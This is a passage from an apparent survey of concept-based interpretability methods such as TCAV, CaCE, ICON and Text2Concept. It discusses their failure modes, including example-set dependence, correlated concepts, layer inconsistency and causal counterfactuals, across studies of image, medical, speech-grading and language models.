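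The direction of a step can matter more than its length. Suppose two activations, a1 and a2, are equal for every image. A network that computes the logit as a1 then gives the same output as one that computes it as 2a2 − a1. But with v_C = (1, 0), S is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second, so their TCAV scores are 1 and 0. A difference of means would avoid this because its two components are equal, so a step along it keeps the activations equal. A separating vector might not, since (1, 0) separates the images as well as (1, 1) does.

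To avoid unrealistic activations, Nicolson and colleagues keep their steps small, typically 1% of the average length of a layer's activations. This limits how far a step can move from realistic activations, but real images may still not vary in that direction. TCAV's own step is infinitely small, and the two networks above still get opposite scores.

### One scene classifier, two example sets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested what happens when only the example set changes. They explained a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, taking their examples from either ADE20k (19,733 images) or Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts, and both are part of Broden, the labelled dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection.

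They compared three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the human concept labels, with a penalty that favours short lists of concepts. For "hockey arena", its top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top five concepts only with Pascal. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a regression can't use a concept that its example set doesn't label.

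Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units compared, depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. It labelled one unit a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

For TCAV, one vector was fitted on ADE20k and another on Pascal for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined images. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, or roughly 85 degrees apart. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. On average, a picture with the concept got a higher value than a picture without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

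Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Sampling error probably contributes too, since vectors can differ considerably even when only the random pictures change. The comparison also covers only the vectors, not the TCAV scores, and two nearly perpendicular vectors can still produce the same score. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the example set changes a vector's meaning than that it changes TCAV's conclusions.

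Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the example set, and they recommend choosing a set that resembles the network's training data. Small changes to the examples can also change the result, so a reader needs to know who chose the examples.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network detects beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. To compare how hard concepts and classes are to learn, they trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18. They measured average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it, and adjusted for how common each concept or class was.

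The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird collection, which Crabbé and van der Schaar also used, as did Bai and colleagues, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The same study then examined ten scene classes with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. Every class had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

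Ramaswamy and colleagues say an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine several poor detectors into a good one. If eleven independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 92% of the time, so a network could recognise bathrooms from eleven objects that it detects badly. A low score for a concept is still a good reason to distrust its vector.

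### How many concepts a person can use

Many concept-based explanations draw on more than a hundred concepts. To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online participants, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs and an explanation for each of four scene classes. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface calculated each class's score from their ticks. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

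| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the highest score to the class the network had predicted. Concepts were hardly better than example images, given the standard deviation of 22 to 30 percentage points between participants.

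When participants chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a limit of 32. The limit reflects preference and effort more than accuracy, which was nearly the same with 8 concepts as with 32. The researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for errors might accept a longer list.

### The same concept at two layers

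The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of examples. Nicolson and colleagues define what it would mean for two layers' vectors to be equivalent. Let q be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, with concept vectors u and v at those layers. The vectors are consistent if, for every input,

q(a + u) = q(a) + v

They prove that, for a smooth q, this is possible only if q is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a function that repeats with period u. Such vectors are hard to find. For a single ReLU with u = 1, a step from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but a step from −3 to −2 leaves it at 0, so no single v fits both.

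Their test measures the distance between the two sides of the equation. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, ordinary concept vectors had a smaller error than random ones, but even vectors optimised to agree had some error. Hardly any non-linear network could reach zero error, so it is more useful to know how often TCAV scores from different layers conflict.

To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues take the share p of layers whose score is above that of random vectors and calculate |2p − 1|. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence, 0.5 if three quarters of them agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.87 for the ResNet-50 and 0.84 for a small network trained on Elements, their dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. It was 0.5 or lower for 14% of concept-class pairs in the ResNet-50 and 23% in the small network.

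In one case, "cross" appeared to raise the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although linear classifiers could detect the shapes at both layers with over 93% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the layers represent different aspects of a concept. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers, which exposes such conflicts but doesn't show which layer's result is correct. He and colleagues' GCAV, which is trained for agreement between layers, can make the scores match, but the proof implies that the vectors will generally still have different effects.

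### Left, right and the corners of the image

A vector for a convolutional layer has a separate entry for each channel at each image position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if it gives every picture with the concept in one place a higher value than every picture with it in another. To check for this, they calculate the length of the vector formed by the entries at each position. For example, in a layer with two positions and two channels, entries of (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right have lengths 5 and 0, so only the left position can affect the TCAV score.

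When the example pictures had stripes only on one side, the vector's length was concentrated on that side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left scored high, while the vector for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. The network had to use position to recognise this class, so these vectors revealed a real property of the network. If an analyst doesn't intend a vector to depend on position, that dependence can distort the score. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the vector's length at each position and comparing the plot with where the concept should appear.

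In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found that vectors for "building" relied heavily on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Summing each channel over all positions before fitting, which gives the vector one weight per channel, made this unintended pattern much less common. Some of it remained, probably because the padding at an image's edges lets the network encode position in its channels. A vector with one weight per channel also can't distinguish left from right when an analyst wants it to.

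### Related concepts and shared negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues say that a vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if it gives every picture with a triangle a higher value than every picture without one. They test for this by calculating the cosine similarity between each pair of concept vectors. When only triangles could be red in the training images, the two vectors became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles". Yet the network correctly identified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the similarities match the expected relationships between concepts, and remembering that a high score may be due to a related concept.

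The negative examples, pictures without the concept, can cause the same confusion, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 70 pictures for each of several signs that dermatologists look for. With random skin images as negative examples, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings often became the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other vector.

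The shared negative examples probably explain this. Suppose visible blood vessels add (2, 0) to the activations, a regular pattern adds (0, 1) and an irregular one adds (0, −1). With lesions without visible vessels as the negative examples, the vector is (2, 1) for regular vessels and (2, −1) for irregular ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly represent "has visible vessels". Comparing regular with irregular patterns directly would give (0, 2), which represents only regularity.

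Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither choice of negative examples produced meaningful TCAV scores. The scores had still looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and the irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

### Which part of the picture a concept predictor uses

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained to predict concepts use the right part of the image. They covered one part of a bird with a black patch and measured how much the predicted concept values changed. If a network predicts tail colour from the tail, covering the tail should change that prediction much more than covering another part.

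| Images | Relevant part covered | Irrelevant part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

For birds, the two changes were nearly equal. In one example, the network predicted the same tail colour when the tail was hidden. Raman and colleagues explain that such networks infer the tail's colour from the head and body. Some of the change may come from the black patches themselves, because they are unusual inputs, but patches in an average colour gave similar results. The results on artificial images show that the test can detect correct behaviour. The shapes in those images varied independently, so the network couldn't infer one from another.

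More varied training data seemed to help. Raman and colleagues trained networks on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset, then compared predictions for images that shared a concept value but differed otherwise. The largest differences between predictions shrank as the number of combinations grew. However, the networks trained on more combinations also had more training images, so variety may not fully explain the improvement. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers on top of large vision models handled new combinations reliably only after training on diverse ones.

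In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic images of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, and people checked that the replacement was visible. None of the concept predictors they tested could reliably detect the new attributes. One gave the altered blue jay the same concept values as an ordinary one, including a blue crown. This is direct evidence that such predictors can infer attributes from the species.

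### New backgrounds and new sentences

Concept vectors fitted after training have the same weakness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors for 148 objects in a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without it. They replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that didn't contain the object.

| How the vector was fitted | Original backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
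|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression, summed over positions | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Object outlines, summed over positions | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The vectors in the last two rows predict whether the object is present at each image position, which makes them less likely to rely on the background. They lost the least accuracy, but they need hand-drawn outlines and can't represent concepts that have no location in the image. Pasting an object onto a random background leaves unnatural edges, which may account for part of the drop in every row.

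In another experiment, they fitted vectors without any pictures of the object. For "horse", they trained a new classifier using pictures without horses that the original had mistaken for horses as the positive examples. Across the 148 objects, the new classifiers recognised the real object 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones, and the two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. High accuracy on new pictures can therefore come largely from features that accompany the object. Still, a step along the ordinary "dog" vector raised the prediction for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and for most other classes about half the time.

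*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the active concepts found by sparse autoencoders matched an image. The concepts matched less often for images unlike the training data, especially in later layers.

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), Karlekar, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on text, fitting vectors to distinguish singular from plural subjects in language models. In the examples used for fitting, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects were in phrases with a relative clause. In GPT-2, an early language model, the vector computed as a difference of means was right 93% of the time on phrases with the same link between number and phrase type, 50% when the two were unrelated, and 6% when the link was reversed. A function that detected only the relative clause would score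 95%, 50% and 5%, so the "plural" vector captured almost nothing about number.

Their method, CARE, fits one direction that all phrase types share and adds a perpendicular correction for each type. The shared direction alone was right 99%, 91% and 84% of the time in the same layer. The corrections are for concepts that a network represents differently in different contexts, because a single direction would miss those differences. The analyst has to know which contexts matter and label them in advance.

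### Vectors made from words

*Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) avoids collecting examples for each concept. It uses CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The method runs ImageNet pictures through both CLIP and the network under study, then fits a linear function Wa + c that predicts CLIP's image vector from the network's activations a. For a concept such as "red food", it uses templates to make phrases like "a photo of red food" and averages CLIP's vectors for those phrases into a single vector t. The concept value is the cosine similarity between t and Wa + c.

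Apart from the scaling in the cosine, the value is t · (Wa + c), which equals (Wᵀt) · a plus a constant. Text2Concept therefore produces an ordinary concept vector, Wᵀt, and once W is fitted, a few words are enough to define a new concept. Moayeri and colleagues tested 28 attributes on a labelled image collection. The chance that an image with an attribute got a higher value than one without it averaged about 80%, although they had used no attribute labels to make the concept vectors.

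The vector still depends on the pictures used to fit W, on the wording of the templates and on whatever CLIP associates with the words. The method can also produce a vector for a concept the network can't represent. Suppose a network recognises tennis balls but discards colour. CLIP's vectors for tennis balls probably reflect yellow, so W learns to predict "yellow" from the network's activations for "tennis ball". The analyst then gets a "yellow" vector for a network that can't distinguish yellow from blue.

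Text2Concept can also help detect when the inputs have changed. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, and found much higher values for "indoors" in ObjectNet. An analyst could monitor such values after deployment and refit the concept functions when the values shift. Like any other concept function, though, this check may be unreliable on the new images, because W may be inaccurate for them.

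### Fitting on images from the deployed setting

Much of the problem goes away if the analyst fits the concept function on data from the setting where the network is used. For the animals in grass, that means photographs of striped and plain animals outdoors instead of swatches. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports this with results on linear probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes often failed on a different kind of task from the one they were fitted on, but worked well when researchers fitted and tested them on each dataset separately. The activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

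Labelled examples of a concept are easiest to get when people already record the concept in their work, as doctors do when they note the signs they see in each scan. A formula can label any number of chess positions, and an engineer worried about a printed timestamp can add one to the network's own images. For other concepts, an expert may need to label only 50 to 100 pictures.

Finding suitable examples is harder before deployment, when the images are private or the concept is rare. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that researchers mostly have to use Broden or the bird collection, because few other large datasets have concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) addresses this shortage with artificial datasets whose concepts researchers can control, but warns that accuracy may be higher on them than on real data.

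The images a network is used on may also differ from its training images. Training images are then better for finding out what the network learned, while current images are better for explaining its current decisions.

Concept vectors can be unusable even when they are fitted on the kind of images the network was trained to classify, as Nicolson and colleagues found for melanoma concepts in skin photographs. A vector for stripes can also be accurate in deployment because it detects a feature that occurs with stripes, such as grass, but only as long as the two keep occurring together.

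## Concepts that occur together, and whether the network uses them

Suppose the example pictures for "man" show men, 90% of whom wear suits, and the comparison pictures show women, 10% of whom wear suits. Let being a man add (1, 0) to a layer's activations and wearing a suit add (0, 1). The difference of means for "man" is then (1, 0.8). If one network's "executive" logit equals the first activation and another's equals the second, a step along this vector raises both logits for every picture. TCAV therefore gives "man" a score of 1 in both networks, although the second network's logit depends only on suits.

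To conclude from a high score that the network uses the concept "man", an analyst has to accept four claims:

1. The vector represents "man" and nothing else. This is false here, because the vector also contains "suit".
2. A step along the vector changes the activations as replacing a woman with a man would. This is false for the same reason, since the step also adds most of a suit.
3. The logit rises along the vector. This is the only claim that TCAV tests.
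4. The effect of a tiny step carries over to the whole concept. This can fail without any correlation, for example if the logit levels off.

Repeated fits would all share this flaw, as with the striped garments. The "red" vector that Nicolson and colleagues found entangled with triangles also had it.

### Changing one concept in the input

A more direct test is to change the concept in the picture, leave everything else alone, and compare the network's predictions. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

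CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probability for a class, and E_g is the average over images from a process g. The notation do(C = 1) means that somebody puts the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contain it. The process g is part of the definition because pasting a car into a photograph may affect the network differently from photographing a street with a car in it.

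In one of their examples, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, but the network recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Suppose it gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 when a bicycle is present and 0.1 otherwise, and bicycles appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 10% of those without. The average prediction is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for pictures with cars and 0.18 for the others. Editing the cars out would not change the predictions, so the causal concept effect (CaCE) of cars is 0, even though the two averages differ by 0.64.

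The pairs of images are hard to make. To measure the effect of "male" on "doctor", you would need to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. When researchers build the images themselves, they can recolour a shape or paste in an object. For other images, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from the code, the class label and the concept value. They either generate two images from one random code, with and without the concept, or take the code of a real image and redraw it with the concept reversed.

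The tests used bars, scenes and faces. The bars were horizontal or vertical, and the concept was their colour. The scenes were pictures of bathrooms and showers with the same object pasted into them. The face networks distinguished women from men, and the concept was blonde hair. The percentages in the table show how often the concept appeared in each class during training.

| Images | Share with concept | True effect | Random code | Real image redrawn | Simple difference | TCAV |
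|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The simple difference compares the average predictions for images with and without the concept, and it was too high in every row. In another test with bars, 90% of the horizontal and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

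Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation caused TCAV's error. Another possible cause is that TCAV counts only signs, so even a negligible effect of colour could score 1.0. Either way, TCAV scored between 0.72 and 0.76 in the three 60/40 rows, whether the true effect was 0.00, 0.05 or 0.13.

The autoencoder learns from the same correlated images, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks and ran them on coloured digits. The effect was 0.152 when they treated the class as the concept, close to the maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for a dummy concept assigned at random. They note that a generator can pass both checks and still give wrong estimates. For the faces, there is no true effect to compare with. The value in the table comes from StarGAN, another image generator, which may have learned the same correlation. Redrawing real images also recovered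 only about half the effect for the strongly biased bars and scenes, perhaps because the code still contained the old concept.

Newer generators give users more control over the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds concept values into a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. A user can switch on the concept "smile" while a separate term keeps the result close to the original photograph.

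### Averaging out a hidden influence

Concept labels can also introduce correlations. In the bird collection used in earlier tests, an annotator marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, apparently because of the colours and reflections in the photograph. A network trained on such labels may learn to predict a green back whenever the whole picture is greenish.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, use the bird's species to remove this influence. They write the label c as

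c = f₁(y) + h(u) + noise

where y is the class and u is a hidden influence on both the image and the label, such as the lighting. If u is independent of the class, averaging the labels within each species leaves f₁(y) plus the same constant for every species. Statisticians call a variable used like y here an instrument. The method replaces each label with its species average, trains a network to predict these averages from images, and then predicts the species from the result.

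For the cormorant, the species average for a green back was 0.12, and the corrected network predicted 0.11. The share of birds whose true species was among the network's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. This gain is only weak evidence that the explanations improved. The new labels depend only on the species, so learning to predict them helps a network identify the species.

The method also depends on u being independent of the class. That is plausible for a passing reflection but not for water behind seabirds, which the averaging would not remove. In simulations, more data didn't remove the bias from ordinary training. The correction recovered the true concepts perfectly only when the hidden influence and the class acted in perpendicular directions.

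Bahadori and Heckerman propose fitting TCAV's vectors to the corrected labels but don't test the idea. Doing so could make TCAV less informative, because a "striped" vector fitted to class averages would separate zebras and tigers from horses and lions, and so would point partly towards zebras in general. Moving along it would then probably raise the zebra logit even if the network didn't use stripes.

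### Scoring the concepts together

*ICON decomposition* traces the false alarms of probes and TCAV to scoring each concept separately. ICON measures how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct outcome, whereas a probe predicts a concept from the activations.

Let A be a table of activations with one row per image, and C a table of the concept values and the outcome for the same images. After standardising every column, ICON finds weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

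Cov(Au, Cv)

This is partial least squares, a standard method for linking two large sets of correlated variables. Au is a weighted mixture of activations, and Cv is the mixture of concepts that varies most strongly with it. ICON subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

ICON then divides each pair's explained variance among the original concepts. It sorts the concepts by their weight in the mixture and adds them to a regression one at a time, crediting each with the extra variance it explains. Suppose an activation mixture has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.5 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6. Scored separately, sex explains 64% of the variance and income 25%. If sex enters the regression first, it is credited with 64% and income with less than 0.1%.

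The credit each concept gets depends on the order in which they enter. If income entered first, it would get 25% and sex 39%. The data alone can't determine the right division, and ICON's rule of favouring the stronger concept is a convention for avoiding false alarms. If a network used both sex and income, the rule could give nearly all the credit to sex.

A concept's total over all the pairs is its share of the layer's variance. These shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1, which makes layers comparable and puts yes-or-no and numerical concepts on the same scale.

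### Known shortcuts and a decoy

The first test of ICON used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images. Another 60 had no effect, but each had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one that did, and 22 were unrelated to anything else. For each of 90 networks, the researchers gave eight methods the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts, then compared the methods' scores with shares calculated from the simulator's causal structure.

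On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing methods. At the logit, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON gave them hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true importance was defined as a share of variance, which ICON measures and which probes and TCAV don't try to measure.

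The second test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained ten VGG16 networks, with the dark outline of a microscope lens added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. As the networks relied more on the lens, its ICON share at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. The ICON share covers only the explained variance. In the two networks shown in detail, trained with the lens in 0% and 40% of the melanoma images, the listed concepts and classes left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer.

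They also audited the network that had never seen the lens, using images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% at the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. To audit a network that had learned to use the lens, they added a decoy timestamp to many of the images with the lens. No network had trained on timestamps, and ICON again gave them less than 1%. TCAV gave them about 9% with signal vectors, but its result varied from 0.5% to 11% with separating vectors.

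The test assumes that the correct answer for an artefact missing from training is zero. But a network can react to a new artefact that resembles a feature it has learned, and a dark ring might look like the edge of a lesion. Comparing the clean network's predictions for the same lesions with and without the lens would show whether it reacts.

### Brain scans and the missing concept

In the brain-scan test, nobody knew beforehand which concepts the network used. The network was trained to recognise binge drinkers from scans of middle-aged and older people, and it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, with drinking adding almost nothing. A linear probe identified drinking, body mass index and past addiction as well as sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated,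 accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

A second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to true age and left about 22% unexplained by any concept on the list. Much of that 22% may be ordinary prediction error, since the estimates explained only 75% of the variation in age. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age.

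The researchers then tested the eight concepts that either method had ranked in its top five after age. For six of them, they could remove the concept's correlation with age from the test set, and doing so never changed the error significantly. They also used a more sensitive test to check whether the estimate still depended on each concept given age and the other seven. It showed small dependencies on the scan's date, reaction time and alcohol use, which were ICON's top three. This agreement is encouraging, but the scores were only 0.001 to 0.004. Blood pressure, which both methods ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.0063, with a p-value of 0.0065.

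ICON's main limits are these:

- It is linear, so a concept that the network encodes along a curve gets too little credit.
- It can't tell whether unexplained variance comes from missing concepts or from nonlinear encoding.
- At hidden layers it measures how much the activations vary with a concept, not how much the output depends on that variation.
- It can't find a concept that the analyst left out.

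Leaving a concept out can also distort the scores of those on the list. Suppose an activation responds only to suits, and the list includes "man" but not "suit". If the correlation between the two is 0.8, "man" will appear to explain 64% of the activation's variance. The list of 30 concepts behind the binge-drinking result has a similar gap. A scanner doesn't record a person's sex, so the network must respond to anatomical differences that go with it, and the list contains none of them. A high completeness score wouldn't rule out that a listed concept is standing in for a missing one.

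### Grading spoken English

In automated speaking tests, fairness depends on separating correlated concepts. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two systems that grade spoken business English from 0 to 6. One uses BERT, a language model, and takes only a transcript as input. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also takes the recording. They fitted concept vectors for gender, being 30 or younger, three proficiency levels and eight first languages, using data from 1,657 speakers.

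The Whisper system's first layer contained much more information about the speakers. Linear classifiers identified gender there with 85% accuracy, compared with 57% at the first layer tested in the BERT system, and Dutch speakers with 89%, compared with 66%. To measure influence, Labroo and colleagues calculated the angle between each concept vector and the gradient of the predicted grade. The table gives the cosine of that angle, which is positive if a step along the vector raises the grade. Its third column shows the typical size of the cosine for a random direction, about 1/√d in a layer with d activations.

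| Layer | Activations | Random direction | At least A2 level | Dutch | Gujarati | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first | 600 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| BERT, second | 20 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Whisper, first | 2,048 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Whisper, second | 64 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the BERT system became more sensitive to proficiency and to Dutch in layers closer to its output, while the Whisper system stayed close to neutral on personal attributes. But even for random directions, cosines tend to be larger in layers with fewer activations. The BERT cosine for Dutch is about twice what a random direction would typically give at both layers, so the increase may only reflect the narrower layer. At the 20-activation layer, the values for Gujarati and female speakers are smaller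 than a random direction would typically give. The "female" classifier at that layer was right only 52% of the time, so its vector hardly represents gender.

Even a clearly positive result for Dutch would not establish bias, because human examiners also gave the Dutch speakers higher scores, 4.46 on average against 3.64 for everyone else. So a vector that separates the two groups partly represents good English, which should raise the grade. Gujarati speakers scored 0.45 below the others, so their vector may partly represent weaker English. Labroo and colleagues therefore read the sensitivities alongside these gaps. Fitting the "Dutch" vector to Dutch and other speakers with matching examiner scores would reduce its overlap with good English, provided the examiners were fair.

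Fitting the vectors to the entries of a sparse autoencoder was meant to give cleaner directions. It made the concepts easier to detect, but in most cases it reduced their measured influence. For Dutch at BERT's second layer, for example, the influence fell from 0.48 to 0.08. The autoencoder was not trained to preserve the directions that affect the grade.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

CaCE assumes that someone can change one concept while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts, since a bar can't become green while remaining red. For these concepts, they compare one value with another instead of comparing presence with absence.

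When one concept causes another, it is harder to decide whether to hold the second fixed while changing the first. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* uses faces, where greater age makes grey hair and glasses more likely. If a classifier judges age only by hair, ageing a brown-haired face has no effect on it unless the hair changes too. The framework lets such consequences follow and calculates the probability that the change is enough to alter the prediction. In an example with two people classified as young, adding glasses altered neither prediction, while grey hair altered the man's. The results depend on which concepts are assumed to cause which, and in these examples a language model chose the causal directions. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also updates a concept's effects and preserves everything else.

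Some concepts can't vary alone even in principle, because other concepts are part of their meaning. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) gives the example of being Catholic. If Sunday Mass and papal infallibility are part of what "Catholic" means, it is unclear what it would mean to change the category while holding those two fixed. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass without altering the category.

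*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for race. In a well-known experiment that seems to show an effect of race, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. But if names and education are part of what makes up race as a social category, nobody can change race while holding them constant.

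One reply is that the experiment changes the employer's perception of race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this reply merely protects the assumptions of causal modelling. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, adds that the employer's perception can't explain why an applicant had fewer earlier opportunities to gain qualifications. Weinberger argues that the experiment changes a signal of race, so the difference in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination if the names don't signal anything else.

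Mossé and colleagues instead describe race and its components at two levels. They compare this to a bird trained to peck at anything red. You can't turn a red object blue without changing its exact shade, but it still makes sense to say that red causes the pecking, because crimson and scarlet have the same effect. Likewise, every change of race is a change in some of its components. Researchers have to state which components count, and others can dispute their choice.

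An auditor faces a similar choice with "man" in an image network. Editing a man into a woman means changing specific features, such as the beard, jaw, hair or clothes. If these edits all move the "executive" logit by about the same amount, one number describes the effect. If changing the suit moves the logit by 2 and changing the face moves it by 0.1, the auditor should report the two effects separately, because their average of 1.05 describes neither.

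## Concept vectors in language models

Analysts fit concept vectors to language models much as they do to image networks. TCAV only estimates how the output would change if the activations moved along a concept vector, but with language models, analysts often add the vector to the activations, let the model continue writing, and check whether the text changes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Each layer produces one list of activations per token, so a sentence of twelve tokens gives twelve points. The analyst collects texts with and without the concept C and takes the difference of means, the signal vector of the earlier sections:

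v_C = (average activations in texts with C) − (average activations in texts without C)

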